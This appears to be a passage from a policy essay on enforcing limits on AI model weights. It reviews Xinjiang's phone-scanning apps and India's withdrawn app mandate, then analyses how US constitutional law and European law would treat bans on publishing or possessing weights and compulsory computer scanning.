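If people can leave a monitoring app closed or never install it, the government needs another way to enforce its use, and in Xinjiang it used the police. Global Voices' *China's Xinjiang Residents Are Being Forced to Install Surveillance Apps* (2017) describes random police checks for the app and cites a Chinese news account on Twitter that said people without it could be detained for ten days.

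Radio Free Asia also reported that police used the app to catch ten Kazakh women who discussed forbidden subjects on WeChat, China's main messaging service. The version the Open Technology Fund studied did not read chats, so the police may have obtained those messages another way.

### What the searches found

Using a leaked police database, Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in Urumqi over nine months in 2017 and 2018, or about nine per phone. The searches found forbidden files on about 1,400 of the phones, or roughly one in 860.

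The table gives the organisation's breakdown of the material police called "violent and terrorist". A phone could hold several kinds of file, so the last column adds up to more than 100%.

| Content | Share of the roughly 1,000 different files found | Share of the 1,400 phones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome material | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
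| Openly political material | Not given | 6% |
| Unidentified | 28% | 48% |

Only about 56 phones, or one in 21,000, held a file that Human Rights Watch could identify as a call for violence. The true number may be higher, because nearly half the phones contained files it could not identify. Having such a call on a phone also does not show that the owner planned violence.

In these cases, the app correctly identified files on the police's list. People came under suspicion for owning a recording of the Quran because the police had included it.

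Human Rights Watch obtained a list of more than 2,000 people held in one detention camp, and about a tenth of them were there because they or a relative had downloaded or shared such material. A former detainee said a 60-year-old man was sentenced to six years in prison and his daughter to three because he had sent her an audio recording of a religious teaching and she had passed it to a friend.

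### Checkpoints and the border

Police also searched phones directly. At checkpoints in Urumqi, they made people plug their phones into devices called "anti-terrorism swords", which copied contacts and messages and compared files with a list. According to The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), police in one neighbourhood of about 30,000 people searched the phones of 2,057 of them this way in one week in April 2018 and recorded no suspects. Police reports mention complaints from people officers had stopped three times in one night.

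Some residents switched to older phones to avoid the trouble. The anthropologist Rune Steenberg, who did the same while working in the region, told The Intercept that police could also plant files on a smartphone and that the owner could never prove it. Punishing people for the files found on their phones depends on their trusting whoever does the searching, and the people of Urumqi had little reason to trust the police.

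At Xinjiang's border, officers used another app, known as Fengcai or BXAQ, on travellers' phones. Journalists exposed it in July 2019 with the help of researchers at Ruhr-Universität Bochum. Cure53's earlier technical review, *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “BXAQ”* (2019), reconstructs how an officer would use it. The officer would take the unlocked phone, install the app and connect the phone to a police Wi-Fi network. The app collects contacts, calendar entries, call records, text messages and a list of installed apps, and checks files against a list of hashes. It then uploads the results unencrypted to a local police server, and the officer removes the app.

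Cure53 considered this app more intrusive than Jingwang Weishi. It took far more data, and an officer installed it, so it did not depend on the owner's cooperation. It also did not have to stay on the phone. Guards connected iPhones to a separate device instead of installing the app, according to The Hacker News (2019).

The border app's list had more than 73,000 entries. They included bomb-making instructions and recruitment leaflets for the Islamic State, but also parts of an Arabic dictionary, information about the Dalai Lama and a song by a Japanese metal band. Police could widen the search by adding entries, without changing the software. Human Rights Watch compared this list with one from March 2018 and concluded that police had added over 21,000 items in about a year.

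### Pressure without a law, and an order that lasted days

In 2021, China's Ministry of Public Security released the National Anti-Fraud Center app, which warns people about suspicious calls, messages and programs. The app was officially voluntary, but local officials, schools and employers pressed people to install it. Human Rights Watch describes a wider trend of authorities requiring apps supposedly meant to fight fraud or control Covid. Many collect location data and identity numbers, with little explanation of how officials use the data. Such pressure can spread an app widely without a public order that people could challenge, but it works less well against someone who has a second device.

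In late November 2025, India's government formally ordered phone makers to start preinstalling a state app, Sanchar Saathi, within 90 days. The app lets users report fraud and block stolen phones, and phone makers had to make sure that users could not disable its functions. Opposition politicians and privacy groups objected that the app could be used for surveillance, and Apple reportedly planned to refuse. The government withdrew the order within a week, on 3 December, and kept the app as a voluntary download.

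India's reversal resembles China's retreat over Green Dam. Both orders affected almost everyone who bought a device and needed the help of large manufacturers that had reasons to resist. In Xinjiang, the authorities targeted a population that could not safely refuse, and did not need Apple or Dell to cooperate.

### Would these methods find model weights?

Software like Jingwang Weishi could search for AI models with small changes to its code. It ignored the file types in which people usually store weights, but a programmer could add those in minutes. Weights are also easy to spot because few other files on a home computer take up 15 GB. But a search based on a list of hashes would miss altered copies, and someone could hide a file's type and hash by putting it in an encrypted archive.

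The larger difficulty is reaching the computers. Police in Urumqi could check phones because people carry them through the streets. A gaming PC stays at home, so police would have to visit the house to check it. Even with checkpoints, a heavily policed city can leave many phones unsearched. Jingwang Weishi searched 1.2 million phones in a city of 3.5 million people, though the gap doesn't measure evasion, since some residents were children or had iPhones.

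The closest precedent is a separate order that a district in Urumqi issued in June 2017. According to a report by the rights group Freedom House, quoted by Global Voices, residents and business owners had to take their phones, laptops, external drives and memory cards to the local police for scanning by 1 August. A similar order for AI models would catch people who had forgotten an old download or were afraid to lie. But someone who wanted to keep a model could copy it to a memory card and leave the card at home.

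Searching a computer for forbidden models would reveal less about its owner's beliefs than searching it for religious recordings. But owners would still have to trust whoever controlled the list of forbidden models, as with Apple's photo matching. Xinjiang is an extreme case because its government was already persecuting the people it searched. A government that answers to courts and voters might keep the list short.

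Better engineering could remove some of the security problems. For example, Green Dam, Jingwang Weishi and the border app all sent or received sensitive data without encryption, which a competent developer would avoid. But better engineering would not make people open a monitoring app, keep it installed or bring in every drive they own for inspection. In Xinjiang, the government relied on police on the streets and the threat of detention to make people comply. A government looking for a few hidden copies of a dangerous model would need at least as much coercion.

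## May a government ban possession of weights, or search computers for them?

Officials in Urumqi could order people to install a scanner without persuading a judge first. American officials would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and may include publishing or keeping a model's weights, and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The Supreme Court has not applied either amendment to weights, so lawyers argue from older cases about encryption, DVDs, 3D-printed guns and obscene films.

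### When is computer code speech?

In the 1990s, the mathematics student Daniel Bernstein wanted to share his encryption program, Snuffle. Export rules required a licence, and the State Department refused to grant one for the program or his academic paper about it. Bernstein sued and won. In 1999, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court did not extend this reasoning to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

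*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that the Bernstein opinion has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and never issued another. Other courts still adopted much of its reasoning. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit protected encryption source code as a way to exchange ideas about programming. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that almost anything can convey ideas about itself. He argued that a padlock isn't speech just because letting someone take it apart is an excellent way to explain how it works.

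A year later, in Universal City Studios v. Corley, the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that its source code was speech but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. A court could therefore accept that weights are speech and still rule against their publisher.

The most important recent ruling concerns files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun maker (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, challenged the law. In the Third Circuit's February 2026 opinion, Krause (2026) describes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol that police cannot trace. The court held that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no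 actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms, 2026).

The company lost because its complaint did not include enough facts to show that the files expressed anything. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling nevertheless improved technology companies' chances because it confirmed that code can qualify for protection. In April, the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In its August petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. A decision could affect open-weight models far more than guns.

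### Do weights express anything?

Weights are less like ordinary speech than a gun design file is, because a person chose the gun's design and an engineer can inspect it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights almost never express anyone's ideas, because a training process produces them and no human can read them. Rozenshtein similarly compares weights to object code. A programmer can quickly follow a small model's source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at its weights.

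Others think the First Amendment does apply. An article in Lawfare says that laws on creating and distributing large language models regulate "pure speech". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) more cautiously told the US government that it might have to tailor any limits on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

One could also defend weights as scientific data, which may be as unreadable as weights are. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down limits on selling data about which drugs doctors prescribe. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. That is true of most downloads, but some researchers study weights to learn how models work. A publisher could cite those researchers as evidence of the expressive use that the Third Circuit looked for.

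Users have a better argument, which works even if weights are not speech. People read a model's output and use it to draft articles, letters and speeches, so taking the model away makes it harder for them to speak and learn. The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks a chatbot's answers are not protected speech, since they express neither the developer's thoughts nor the user's. But he says the First Amendment also protects listening and tools for speech, such as loudspeakers, though less strongly than it protects speech itself.

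Rozenshtein accepts that a ban could violate users' rights. A government could not ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code. He adds that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. Hosted models are enough for someone who wants help with a recipe, but not for a dissident who can't safely send her questions to a company.

### How strict would the test be?

Courts apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, to most laws that restrict speech because of its message. The government must show that it is pursuing a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

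Intermediate scrutiny is easier for the government to satisfy. Courts use it when a law targets what something does and restricts speech only as a side effect. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option. If a court decided that weights had no First Amendment protection at all, the government would normally need only a rational reason for its ban.

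Three made-up bans on publishing show how much the wording could matter:

- **A ban on models that criticise the government** would fail, whichever test a court chose for other limits on weights.
- **A ban on models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train** might survive intermediate scrutiny, but it would probably fail strict scrutiny because it would cover harmless models that the government could have tested.
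- **A ban on models that give serious help with biological weapons in a test** would probably survive intermediate scrutiny and have a fair chance under strict scrutiny. The government would need evidence that the model adds a lot to what an attacker could already find elsewhere.

A critic could say that even the last ban targets a message, because the testers judge what the model writes. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* answers this objection in discussing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have stopped developers from openly releasing some models unless they could reasonably rule out extreme dangers. The article compares this restriction to a ban on fires during a dry year, which is lawful even if protesters can't burn effigies for a while. It accepts that regulators would go too far if they rejected every safety certificate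 without reading it or set standards nobody could meet.

A ban on Chinese models would need a different justification from the TikTok law. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld that law, which required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and relied on the risk that China would collect data about millions of Americans. That risk is much smaller with open weights, because a model running offline sends nothing to China. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Court struck down a rule that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. That case would help an American who wanted to read what a Chinese model writes, although a model, unlike a leaflet, can also write malware.

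*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

A Minnesota case may show how courts treat limits on AI tools. In August 2026, the state began enforcing a ban on letting users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech. The trial judge left the law in force without deciding that question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order is a warning to other states, but it does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

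### Licensing with safeguards

A law requiring a licence before publication would face a further problem, because American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from saying something instead of punishing them afterwards. It is unclear whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The system would then have a better chance of surviving if courts later decided that weights are speech.

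The Supreme Court described protections of this kind in Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. Under the ruling, the board had to decide quickly. To ban a film, it had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. A licensing agency for weights could work the same way, with published criteria and a fixed deadline. The MONITOR Act's approval process would need such protections if courts treated weights as speech.

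This system suits weights less well than films. A court can still order cinemas to stop showing a film that opened because a censor missed a deadline, but if an agency misses a deadline and a developer publishes dangerous weights, a later court order won't remove the copies. Legislators may therefore want the agency's silence to count as a refusal, but that would let it block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. A better compromise would be a short delay, long enough to test the model, after which the agency would have to publish its reasons or go to court. Judges could examine the most dangerous test results in private.

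Research papers have a much stronger claim to protection than weights do, because people write papers to explain ideas. MIRI's proposed ban on some AI research would therefore be harder to defend in an American court than a ban on publishing a particular model.

### Can a state punish people for keeping a model?

A ban on possession would reach into people's homes, where the First Amendment can protect even material that nobody may sell.

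In Stanley v. Georgia, police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of film in a desk drawer. They watched the films and arrested him for possessing obscene material. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1969, holding that Georgia could not tell someone what to read or watch at home, though it could punish the sale of obscene films.

The Court made an exception for child abuse images in 1990, in Osborne v. Ohio. Ohio had prosecuted a man for keeping four sexual photographs of a boy in his home. The Court accepted three reasons for punishing possession. Punishment reduces demand for new images, and with it the abuse of children. It also encourages people to destroy pictures that continue to harm the child in them. Finally, abusers may use such pictures to persuade other children to take part. The Court also noted that much of the market had gone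 underground, which made it hard to stop by pursuing only producers and distributors.

That last point helps a government that wants to ban a model already in circulation, but most of the other reasons do not. Training a general-purpose model does not normally require anyone to commit a crime against a child, and keeping a copy does not expose a victim again. In 2002, in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition, the Court refused to extend the exception to sexual images that appeared to show children but were made without real ones. It said the government could not ban them merely because they might encourage someone to commit a crime.

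A footnote in Stanley offers a closer comparison. The Court said states could still punish people for possessing drugs, guns or stolen goods. It also left room for laws against possessing documents that could be used to injure the United States, since there might be compelling reasons to override the right to possess them. A model that can guide someone through making a virus has features of both a weapon and a dangerous document, but the same file can help its owner write poems and understand tax law.

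A dangerous general-purpose model therefore resembles the films in Stanley more than the photographs in Osborne, but it resembles a weapon more than either. More specialised models are more like weapons, so a government could more easily defend banning a small model trained only to design pathogens than banning GLM-5.3. Britain's offence, which covers models made or adapted to create child abuse images, is much closer to the one in Osborne.

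In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin applied Stanley to AI-generated pictures. Prosecutors accused a man of using an image model at home to make obscene pictures of children who did not exist. The judge dismissed the charge of possessing them but allowed other charges, including one for sending such pictures to a teenager. The government appealed. The decision concerned the pictures, not the model, but it shows that Stanley can still protect what someone keeps on a private computer.

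The right to possess something does not include a right to obtain it. In 1973, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to ban the import of obscene films even if the importer only wanted to watch them at home. Obscene films have no constitutional protection outside the home, unlike most of what a chatbot writes, so the decision would not automatically make Senator Hawley's import ban constitutional. But it shows that courts may uphold a ban on importing or selling something even when they would reject a ban on having it at home.

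### What would police need to search one computer?

Even if the government could lawfully ban possession of weights, the Fourth Amendment would generally require police to get a warrant before searching a private computer for them. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the place to be searched and the things police may seize. In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that police normally need a warrant to search a phone, even after lawfully arresting its owner.

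A record that someone downloaded the weights before a ban might not give police probable cause to search that person's computer. If 99.9% of downloaders obeyed the ban, only one in a thousand would still have a copy. Courts don't define probable cause as a percentage, but one in a thousand would be far too low. Police would need other evidence, such as a download after the ban, an offer to share the file, or signs of an attack made with it.

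A warrant also doesn't guarantee that police can read the disk. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves, but American courts disagree about whether that covers revealing a password. Someone who encrypts forbidden weights may therefore be able to keep them hidden, although a court could still convict the person on other evidence.

### Could a law require every computer to scan itself?

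A compulsory scanner would search everyone's computer without a reason to suspect anyone in particular. The Fourth Amendment was a response to general warrants, which let British officers search homes and papers without naming a suspect, so a law requiring such a scanner would come close to what the amendment was written to prevent.

The government's best argument would come from drug cases. In 1984, the Supreme Court held that testing a powder was not a search if the test could reveal only whether it was cocaine. In 2005, it said the same about a trained dog sniffing a car during a lawful traffic stop, because nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding illegal drugs. A scanner that compared the hashes of files with the hash of one forbidden model, and reported only exact matches, would likewise reveal almost nothing about lawful files.

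This argument has several weaknesses. The dog never entered the car, while a scanner runs inside the owner's computer. In 2012, the Court held that police had carried out a search by attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, because they had intruded on his property to get information. A year later, it held that bringing a drug-sniffing dog to the front door of a house was also a search. A scanner that read people's prompts to recognise forbidden uses would also reveal more than illegal files.

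Courts allow some searches without individual suspicion, such as security checks at airports, when the purpose goes beyond ordinary policing. In 2000, the Supreme Court rejected roadblocks meant to find drugs but said police could almost certainly use one to stop an imminent terrorist attack. A government might rely on that exception for a short search after a specific threat, but it would have much more trouble justifying a permanent scanner on every PC.

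If a device blocked a forbidden model without reporting it to anyone, the Fourth Amendment objection would be weaker because the government would learn nothing about the owner, though the software would still have to check the owner's files. The owner could still argue under the First Amendment that the block took away a tool for reading and writing. How courts would treat such a device is uncertain.

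### Why voluntary scanning is different

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A company that checks its customers' files for its own reasons, such as keeping illegal images off its servers, can usually pass what it finds to the police. Apple's abandoned photo-matching plan would have relied on this distinction, because no law required Apple to scan.

United States v. Ackerman shows how a private company's scan can lead to a government search. AOL, an email provider, automatically compared attachments with hashes of known child abuse images, and its filter matched one of four pictures attached to an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. In 2016, the Tenth Circuit held that the centre was part of the government for this purpose, or at least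 its agent, because Congress had given it special law-enforcement duties and powers. The court also held that the analyst had carried out a search by opening more than AOL had examined. Ackerman's conviction was later upheld because the centre had acted in good faith.

The ruling, written by Neil Gorsuch before he joined the Supreme Court, means that a government can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by having an organisation that calls itself private do the searching. But the court did not treat AOL's own scanning as a government search. Federal law requires providers to report child abuse images they discover, but doesn't require them to look for such images. If it did, defendants could argue that every provider was acting for the government, and courts might exclude the evidence.

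The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in a 1989 case about drug tests on railway workers. It held that tests by private companies could count as government searches if federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. It then upheld the tests because railway workers have safety-critical jobs in a heavily regulated industry, a reason that doesn't apply to someone who merely owns a gaming PC.

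A platform like Hugging Face could therefore choose to scan uploads for a forbidden model. Microsoft could build a similar check into Windows, although its customers might object as strongly as Apple's did. A government order to scan would change the legal position of both companies, and a threat to punish companies that declined might do the same.

### What European law would allow

European courts ask whether a measure has a clear legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate, and they rely less on separate categories of speech and search. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, personal data and freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, protects private life and expression in similar terms.

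A targeted search on reasonable suspicion can meet this standard, but general scanning is much harder to justify. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a copyright group force an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic. The court said the filter would interfere with the provider's business and its customers' data, and might block lawful material. In 2020, the court allowed governments to have all users' communications data analysed automatically, but only for a limited time and in response to a serious threat to national security.

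The legal protection of encryption is another obstacle. In Podchasov v. Russia (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to private life by requiring the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt messages. The judges noted that weakening encryption for a few suspects could weaken it for everyone. A scanner on the device leaves encryption intact, so the case does not settle whether such a scanner would be lawful. But in 2023 the legal service of the Council of the EU warned that the original "Chat Control" proposal, which could have required such scanners, risked violating the essence of the right to privacy, which a government cannot justify even for a good cause.

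A European ban on possessing a particular model might survive a legal challenge if the model was very dangerous and the law made exceptions for researchers and for people who did not know what they had. Scanning every computer for it would be much harder to defend.

### Why the law favours chokepoints

The US government has much more freedom to inspect businesses than homes. It can inspect gun dealers without a warrant because they belong to a closely regulated industry. The Supreme Court has put few industries in that group, and chip sellers and data centres may not qualify. Even so, officials can usually demand an ordinary business's records if its owner can challenge the demand before complying.

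Customers have less protection for information that a company holds about them. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no Fourth Amendment right to stop officials from getting their bank records or the phone numbers they have dialled. In 2018, it made an exception for long records of a phone's location, because these reveal so much about someone's life. A record that a person bought nine H100s or rented a server probably falls under the older rule. The table shows how US law would probably treat each kind of limit.

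| Limit | Main constitutional issue | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration and data-centre inspection | Searches of businesses | Lawful with suitable procedures |
| Bar on publishing a model that fails a safety test | Speech | Probably lawful if narrow and open to prompt review |
| Bar on publishing all large models | Speech | Uncertain |
| Ban on possessing a general-purpose model | Private reading and use | Uncertain, and weaker than a ban on publishing |
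| Search of a suspect's computer | Probable cause | Lawful with a warrant |
| Compulsory scanning of all computers | Searches without suspicion | Probably unlawful |

The law therefore favours limits at chokepoints, especially chips and data centres, where rules raise few questions about speech. Rules against publishing weights also spare private computers, but they raise many such questions.

The same law protects people less when they move from local AI to hosted AI. Many courts would require a warrant for the text of someone's chats, as they do for emails, but the Fourth Amendment does not stop a provider from reading the chats and reporting what it finds. The government needs a warrant to get a conversation with a model on a home computer unless the owner shares it.
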